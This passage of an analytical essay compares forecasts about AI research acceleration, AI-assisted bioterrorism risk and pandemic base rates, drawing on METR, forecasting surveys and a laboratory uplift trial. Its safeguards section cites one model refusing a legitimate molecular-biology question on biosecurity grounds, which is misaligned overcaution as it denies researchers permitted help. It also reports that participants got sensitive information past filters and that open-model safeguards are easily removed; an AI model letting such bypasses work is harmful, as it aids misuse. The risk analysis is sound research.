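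All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement should make him a little more confident, but not nearly as much as agreement between three separate studies would. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before choosing his inputs for it. The methods also share a model and forecasts of computing power, and they partly measure the same thing, the success of a few programming tools in 2025 and 2026.

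Suppose that each method typically misses by 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three would typically miss by about 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would miss by about 11 months, hardly better than one method alone. Kokotajlo found that the date implied by the scenario's pace also agreed, but the grading uses revenue and the speed-up of programmers too, so this fourth date adds less evidence than it seems to.

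### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The scenario's central claim is that automated programming speeds up research enough to produce better AI, which speeds up research further. The first part can be tested with data from Anthropic, whose staff added eight times as much code per person each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimates what this means for research. If researchers used to spend half their time programming and AI does not help with the other half, a standard economic formula gives

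speed-up of researchers = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether code can't replace other work or easily can. If it can't, researchers will have moved most of their time to the other work, so AI must have made programming more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If it easily can, they will spend most of the day programming, so programming only needs to be five times as fast.

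The amount of code may be misleading. In METR's earlier trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's best guess is 2.5.

When researchers work faster, the company's overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55 to get the overall speed-up. A 2.8-fold speed-up for researchers then becomes 1.8-fold overall. Anthropic had said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace, and that it helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgement.

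The November revision drew mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study that found progress there had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate from test scores as a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

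That would mean AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as fast to produce that gain, close to what Kwa had estimated from the amount of code. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, which by the same rule would make the company almost four times as fast. The staff are probably overestimating their gains, as programmers did in METR's earlier trial, where they thought AI had made them about 20% faster but it had made them about 20% slower. The rule may also understate how much other things hold research back.

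METR's 1.7 also isn't directly comparable to the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026. The scenario's figure covers only software progress, while METR's covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the software part, it must be speeding up that part by a factor of more than 1.7.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The OpenAI staff data that Naam contrasts with METR's tests also fall well short of the scenario.

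The evidence is weaker for the next step, from programming to inventing new methods. The Indian Express reports that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would play a larger role soon.

Anthropic said in April that AI helped less with research judgement than with other things. But Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas are promising, on tasks with checkable answers. A model could develop this skill before it can come up with good ideas itself.

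The evidence supports a large gain from AI's help but does not yet show a feedback loop, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The acceleration that METR measured could have come from a single useful advance in programming tools or from the early stage of a loop. Progress in 2027 should continue at roughly the new speed if the cause was a single advance, whereas in a loop each new model should raise the speed again, including on problems that call for new ideas.

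## Forecasts of epidemics caused with help from chatbots

Events ran somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario, but in 2025 they ran ahead of what a group of biologists and forecasters had expected. The group had put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a strong team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but one had done it by April 2025, which raised the question of whether the forecast should now be 1.5%.

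### The survey and the test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% had worked in both fields and 78% had doctorates. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated this chance under 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026.

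| What the experts were to suppose | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The tournament forecasters gave similar answers.

The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions in their fields. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with teams of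 virologists and found that it matched the best of them. AI had probably also gained a second ability from the survey, answering long questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected AI to gain the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

### Should the forecast now be 1.5%?

TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) told readers that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier. There is a good argument for taking this step. A forecaster's overall estimate should be an average of the estimates for the cases where the condition holds and where it does not:

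0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the chance that AI matches the team by early 2026, and r is the risk if it doesn't. If p was 5%, r was about 0.24%. Once a model has matched the team, p is 1 and the equation gives 1.5%. The survey's figures are group medians, so they need not fit the equation exactly, but each forecaster's own figures should. A forecaster who stays at 0.3% must therefore think that the 1.5% was a mistake, or that there is relevant news besides the test result.

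When an ability arrives sooner than expected, other things have usually changed too. People who thought an ability was at least five years away, and had to imagine it arriving within about a year, may have pictured AI leaping ahead in every way, with models that could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. The actual event was narrower, since one chatbot got a good score on a written test. This difference matters less than it first seems, because AI has also advanced faster than expected in many other ways, so the real world of 2026 resembles the imagined one at least in that respect.

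A more serious problem arises if the test measures less than the experts supposed. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 1.7% if a high score means chatbots give real help to attackers, and 0.3% if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 85% sure that the score is a good guide will give a conditional forecast of about 1.5%. If later evidence reduces that confidence to 20%, the forecast should fall to about 0.6%, even though the model has passed the test.

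The experts may have read a lot into the test score. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, which is far more alarming. Either they assumed that a model with such a score would also have many other dangerous abilities, or they did not distinguish much between frightening scenarios. Either way, the 1.5% is a poor measure of how much the score alone should change the estimated risk.

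Another difficulty is that human-caused epidemics can result from accidents as well as attacks. Parry, Williams and colleagues count accidental releases in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study from the same institute. If the experts of 2025 also counted them, and half of their 0.3% came from accidents that chatbots don't make more likely, the risk of an attack would have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%, for the total to reach 1.5%.

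Parry and colleagues also came closest to testing whether forecasters adopted the higher figure. Later in 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists, they surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. Respondents disagreed widely, with a quarter of the answers at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher.

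This was a different panel, and some members may not have known about the test result. But the forecast would also have stayed at 0.3% if people didn't react to a sign they had said would alarm them. Anyone can decide that a test was uninformative once a model has passed it, just as Tetlock's experts found reasons why their failed forecasts had been nearly right. That excuse is more convincing if someone then checks the link between the test and the danger, with predictions recorded beforehand.

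As with bird flu, years without an epidemic will not settle which forecast is right. Even a hundred such years would favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only a little more than three to one. Useful evidence has to come from the steps between a test score and an epidemic.

### From the test to the laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 examined whether chatbots help beginners, and their results seem to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes per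 question.

The chatbots often did better alone than when beginners used them. On the virology test, beginners with chatbots scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Even on a written test, then, a model's own score overstates what a beginner can achieve with it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the other study, a trial in a real laboratory run by Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models'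 safety filters switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict these results:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with chatbots too |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
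| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it is for a beginner, though with 17 virologists the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

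So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't rule out that chatbots helped. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely but that a precise estimate would need more participants.

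How long this result stays reassuring depends on why the chatbots helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better chatbots may not help much more.

But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the participants' conversations that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Models in 2026 give accurate advice more often. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial measured a weakness that developers have since been fixing. Some of the trial's results also count against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Growing cells was supposed to require an experienced teacher, yet 55% of participants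 without chatbots managed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against treating inexperience as a defence, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered the survey again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what their estimates would be after a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median would be 0.7% if 25% of the chatbot group and 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

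That last figure is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza. Both panels seem to have associated a risk of well over 1% with beginners who succeed about half the time. The best reason not to adopt the 1.5% is that when a model matched the virologists in 2025, only about one beginner in twenty could complete an easier set of tasks with its help.

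The 0.2% forecast also needs revising because it reflects a trial of models that are now more than a year old. The forecasters expected only 7% of the chatbot group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those estimates are cautious, and forecasters in this field have already expected models to reach a test score at least five years later than they did. A reasonable forecast at the end of 2026 would be above 0.2% but well below 1.5%, and repeating the trial with current models would narrow that range more than another written test would.

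### Righetti's step-by-step estimate

The survey experts went from an AI ability to an epidemic in one judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) splits the path into steps and considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. For each of three levels of education, it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles and the share who would try in a given year. The sum across the three levels is the expected number of serious attempts per year. Multiplying that by the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, about 20%, gives the yearly risk of an epidemic, and multiplying again by deaths per epidemic gives expected deaths per year.

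Righetti then supposed that AI had crossed two thresholds. The first was a controlled trial showing that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make influenza, and the second was a panel of experts judging AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures.

| Estimate | Yearly risk without the AI abilities | With them |
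|---|---|---|
| Righetti, small-scale attackers only | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, same scenario | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Experts in the 2025 survey, any human cause | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The survey's 1.5% and Righetti's 1.0% are similar figures with very different conditions, since a written test could trigger the first but the second requires people to succeed in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with chatbots than without them, with a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points either way. A gain of 10 points was therefore outside the margin, even on easier tasks than making influenza. On Righetti's model, the risk from small-scale attackers in mid-2025 was still close to 0.15%, although a chatbot had matched the virologists.

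Dividing the estimate into parts also shows which assumptions affect it most. The number of people able to make a virus rises about 11-fold when AI crosses the thresholds, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. But he also assumes AI would double the share of these non-specialists who try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million among science graduates. On a rough calculation from the central values, leaving that share unchanged would cut the 1.0% estimate by a little under half.

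This number also has the weakest evidence behind it. Pinker's argument that few people want to cause mass death, and that fewer still have the expertise, also appears in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. A chatbot could supply some of the expertise, but no laboratory trial can measure how many people would want to use it. That uncertainty helps explain why Righetti's range for the higher figure is so wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

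Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* argues that the number of steps will keep the risk low. Seven steps with a 50% chance each have only a 0.8% chance of all succeeding, so it argues that help with a few of them will not change much. If AI raised two of the seven to 70%, the total would rise to only 1.5%. But help with every step would be dangerous, because raising all seven to 70% would give 8%, ten times the original chance. The calculation also leaves out that a patient person can retry a failed step, as the participants in the trial could. Olvera's argument is therefore good evidence about chatbots that help mainly with planning, but much weaker evidence about ones that also give sound laboratory advice.

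The similarity between Righetti's results and the survey's should not add much confidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run Righetti's survey of reviewers and both exercises drew on the same small field. Righetti also worked on Active Site's trial, and writes in a post for METR (2026) that its result suggests the risk was lower than most experts had thought from test scores alone, but that trials may underestimate how much AI can help people who have more time to learn to use it. The trial covered only beginners. Help for teams of experts may matter more, and Righetti thinks researchers should start working out how to study it.

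### Safeguards and the 0.4% forecast

In 2025, before the laboratory evidence was available, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 at AI Safety Level 3, a stricter level than it had given its earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that one reason was Anthropic's own trials, in which beginners with the model did notably better at planning how to acquire such weapons.

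A classification of this kind is not a forecast that an attack is likely, because "We cannot rule it out" is compatible with a risk of 0.2% or 1.5%. Precautions can be worthwhile at either figure. Righetti's reviewers thought that crossing the two thresholds would add about 6,000 expected deaths a year, even with the yearly risk of an epidemic at only 0.6%. Righetti also points out that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to prove they are needed will have them too late.

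The experts in the 2025 survey expected safeguards to remove most of the extra risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place. The first would require the most capable models to be proprietary, so that users could not download and alter them, and to be protected against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Under the second, the law in major economies would require companies that make custom DNA to check both their customers and the sequences ordered.

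The first set is only partly in place. Developers of proprietary models have added filters, but almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of 2025. Anyone can also download capable models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says the downloadable models her team tested were comparable to the leading proprietary ones, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack.

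Stricter filters also get in the way of legitimate research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a method of preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the downloadable models answered, and an expert rated the best of them above an earlier Claude model. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a safeguard on some models can send honest users to models with fewer protections.

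Screening of DNA orders has advanced further, at least in the United States. In July 2026 Gammack, the head of a DNA company, wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening still depended largely on voluntary cooperation, and that providers who skipped it could take business from those who screened. A new federal standard was due to take effect on 13 October, under which companies must look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those that resemble a known threat. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to do this.

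In giving the survey's 0.4% estimate, the experts assumed that screening was compulsory in all the major economies and that no frontier models could be downloaded. If a forecaster rejects the 1.5% estimate because the real world differs from the one the experts imagined, the same reason applies to the 0.4%.

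## The cases compared, with base rates and larger samples

Only two of the seven named routes, both concerning AI, have so far developed roughly as forecast. They are training ever larger neural networks and using AI to automate programming.

| Forecast | Named route | The route since then | The outcome since then | Direction of error | How the forecasters revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pig virus spreads from an army camp | Died out at the camp | No pandemic that winter; a mild H1N1 virus, probably from a laboratory, spread in 1977 | Too high | Hardly at all during the programme; its leaders still defended most of it in 2006 |
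| Bird flu, from 2003 | H5N1 begins to spread easily between people | Has not happened | Other viruses caused the 2009 pandemic and COVID-19 | Too high for H5N1 soon, too low for other viruses | WHO added unknown pathogens in 2018 and moved to virus families in 2024 |
| Bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, 2002–2008 | Terrorists attack, or a pathogen escapes | No large attack; an escape is disputed | COVID-19 killed millions | Probably too high for attacks, unknown for accidents | Allison repeated nuclear forecasts with later dates; Rees and Pinker used a substitute test |
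| AI rewriting itself, 2008 | One small program improves its own code within weeks or hours | Has not appeared in that form | Large training runs produced broadly capable AI | Too sudden and too local, with no date to score | Yudkowsky stopped treating self-improvement as necessary but kept the main conclusion |
| Computing power, 2020 | Developers train ever larger neural networks | Appeared, and moved faster than forecast | Human-level AI by about 2053: still open | Too slow | Cotra moved from about 2053 to 2040 |
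| AI 2027, 2025 | AI automates programming, then research | Under way, at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace by August 2026 | Not due yet | Slightly too fast; the slower dates of late 2025 now look too slow | Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026 |
| Epidemics with help from chatbots, 2025 | A chatbot matches expert virologists and helps attackers | The chatbot came at least five years early, but beginners gained little in the laboratory | The forecast is for 2028 | Too slow on the test, too high on help for beginners | The median stayed at 0.3%, then fell to 0.2% |

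### What the cases have in common

Both of the routes that developed as described continued trends that people were already measuring. By 2020 the computing power developers used for training had been doubling every six months for eight years, and AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends until the end of 2026. Most of the other routes depended on something that had never happened. H5N1 had never spread easily between people, terrorists had never killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon, and no program had kept improving itself for long. Whether a route continued an existing trend may explain the record better than whether it involved disease or AI.

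Swine flu fits less neatly, because the Fort Dix virus had already spread between soldiers. AI 2027 doesn't fit neatly either, because the takeoff it describes would be a first too.

The disease forecasters mostly gave their named routes too high a probability, while the AI forecasters mostly expected new abilities too late. The AI pattern is clearer for test scores and computing power than for what people accomplish with AI. Beginners with chatbots did far worse in the laboratory than virologists had expected, and by February 2026 AI had sped up research much less than AI 2027 had predicted. Forecasters may expect AI's abilities too late and its effects too early, although METR's November findings at Anthropic are evidence against the claim about effects.

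In the bird flu and self-rewriting AI cases, the outcome came by a route that forecasters had not singled out. Anyone who stopped expecting a pandemic or capable AI because the named route had failed would have been wrong both times. The swine flu and bioterrorism cases are less clear, because they depend on whether the 1977 influenza counts as a pandemic and on where COVID-19 came from.

Forecasters who had published numbers, such as Cotra and Kokotajlo, generally changed them when the evidence changed. The chatbot survey is an exception, since a later panel still answered 0.3% after a model had matched the virologists.

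### Why famous forecasts are a poor sample

Seven cases are too few to settle how reliable these forecasts are, and most are well known because something about them was remarkable. The 1976 forecast is famous because the American government vaccinated at least 40 million people and then stopped the program. H7N9, which CDC gave its highest pandemic risk score in 2017, almost stopped infecting people soon afterwards and attracted far less attention.

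This kind of selection can greatly distort the record of AI forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced well-known AI predictions to their original sources. About 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

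Some of the best-known predictions were also less extreme than their reputation. People often quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quote may be inaccurate, since Minsky denied saying it and the article also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald".

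In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nearly three quarters expected to wait more than 20 years, which suggests that the field as a whole was much less optimistic than the famous quotations imply.

One optimist was I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion and guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine that could start one for about 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimate had moved 16 years later in the space of eight years.

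### The tournament of 2022

A forecasting tournament avoids part of this problem, because its organisers fix the questions before anyone knows which will become interesting. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded people for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with very good records in earlier tournaments). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025.

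The participants badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
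| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models led to all four of these misses, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

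The participants made the opposite mistake with climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI questions alone don't show that experts are better forecasters. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

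Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

This is a good result for forecasts that name no route, but the questions favoured the simple rules. Many were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Suppose an event has a 9% chance of happening within three years, and each forecast is scored by the squared difference between its probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so that lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 0% scores 0 and the correct forecast of 9% scores 0.008. Over many such events, the 9% forecasts would average 0.082 and the 0% forecasts 0.090, but the 0% forecast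 would get the better score 91% of the time.

The scores also measure only whether people were right about outcomes. Someone who made a good forecast by imagining the wrong route would score as well as someone who imagined the right one, so the tournament cannot show how often named routes come true.

Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions did not show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. A correlation may still appear after 2030, when the next large group of questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

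### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In mid-January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions covering a much shorter period than the 2020 model. In each of five fields, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Cotra scored the predictions as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog that carried them, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

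| Field | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
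| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a highly regarded one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Done in spirit |

The last entry was ambiguous because AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people who replied to Cotra on X doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper. The birthday party was unclear because Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone reporting it, and Sol thought it had not happened.

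Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. If the probabilities were right, five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if spread evenly over the period. The actual number was between two and five, depending on how the unclear cases are counted, so the count alone doesn't show that progress was faster. The evidence for faster progress is how thoroughly AI passed the mathematics tasks and how close it seemed to be in video. Another of Cotra's January forecasts, about the length of software tasks that AI could complete, already looked too low by early March.

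The tasks are also not typical of work in general. Cotra chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Partly for that reason, Cotra did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme milestones. Still, Cotra erred in the same direction in 2020 and, by much less, in 2026, even though several people whose judgement Cotra respected had said the 2026 predictions were too optimistic about AI.

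### How often pandemics happen

Pandemics have a longer record than AI systems do, but the base rate depends on what one counts. If n pandemics occurred in the 109 years from 1918 to 2026, and they come at random at a steady rate, then

P(at least one in ten years) = 1 − e^(−10n/109)

| What counts | Number since 1918 | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As deadly, as a share of the population, as 1918 | 1 | 9% |
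| At least as many deaths as COVID-19: 1918 and COVID-19 itself | 2 | 17% |
| The same, with HIV/AIDS | 3 | 24% |
| Influenza pandemics: 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 | 4 | 31% |
| Those four and COVID-19 | 5 | 37% |
| Those five and the influenza of 1977 | 6 | 42% |
| All of these, with HIV/AIDS and Zika | 8 | 52% |

The last additions are debatable. HIV/AIDS has killed at least 36 million people, but Gizmodo notes that not everyone calls it a pandemic. Zika killed few people but spread across many countries.

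The estimate depends on the dates as well as the definition. Starting the count with a pandemic raises the rate, and starting in 1919 instead lowers the ten-year chance from 37% to 31%. Counting only from 2000, with two pandemics in 27 years, raises it to 52%. Even with a fixed definition and period, five events are a small sample, and the usual 95% range for the underlying rate would put the ten-year chance between about 14% and 66%.

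Some researchers have used simulation to try to improve on simple counting. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the next year. Each simulation drew a pathogen's properties at random from plausible ranges, then modelled its spread through the world's population, accounting for travel, medical care and government responses.

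*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses four centuries of history. It measures an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. From 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, it estimates the chance, P(i), that a given epidemic stays below intensity i. If n epidemics occur in a year, the chance that at least one exceeds i is 1 − P(i)ⁿ. The paper averages this chance over the yearly numbers of epidemics from 2000 to 2019.

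| Event | Estimate from | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A respiratory pandemic with at least 1 million deaths | Madhav and colleagues | 6.3% | 48% |
| The same, at least 10 million deaths | Madhav and colleagues | 4.2% | 35% |
| A death toll like that of COVID-19 | Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 18–26% |
| The intensity of COVID-19 | Marani and colleagues | 1.7% | 16% |
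| The same, if nobody had tried to control it | Marani and colleagues | 0.5% | 5% |
| At least 100 million deaths | Madhav and colleagues | 0.6% | 6% |
| The intensity of 1918 | Marani and colleagues | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The two methods agree better than the table suggests. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 pandemic would kill about 140 million people over three years in today's population. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, the chance of a pandemic at least that deadly is roughly 0.3% a year, close to the 0.25% from the historical method. Both are well below the rate of about 0.9% a year (9% per decade) from counting one such event since 1918. Marani and colleagues estimate that the risk was about 1 in 91 a year in 1918 but has since fallen to 1 in 400 because fewer epidemics now begin each year. If new diseases emerged three times as often, as environmental change might cause, the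 risk would rise to 1 in 127.

The chance of a pandemic "as bad as COVID-19" depends on which death toll is used. The 2–3% a year corresponds to pandemics with about 22 to 35 million deaths in the same simulations. Governments had reported 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022, though the true toll was much higher. Using the reported deaths gives nearly 5% a year, or almost 40% in ten years. Marani and colleagues' best-known figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, refers to a deadlier version that nobody tried to control. Their method gives 82% for COVID-19 as it actually happened.

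These estimates also leave out some routes. Marani and colleagues exclude HIV/AIDS because it is still active. Madhav and colleagues exclude bioterrorism, laboratory accidents and pathogens unknown to science, so they call their results a lower bound. In their simulations, influenza causes about 64% of the expected deaths and new coronaviruses cause the rest. A planner who prepared only for influenza would therefore ignore more than a third of those deaths, even before counting the routes that the model omits.

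### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to help judge how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years of ordinary progress:

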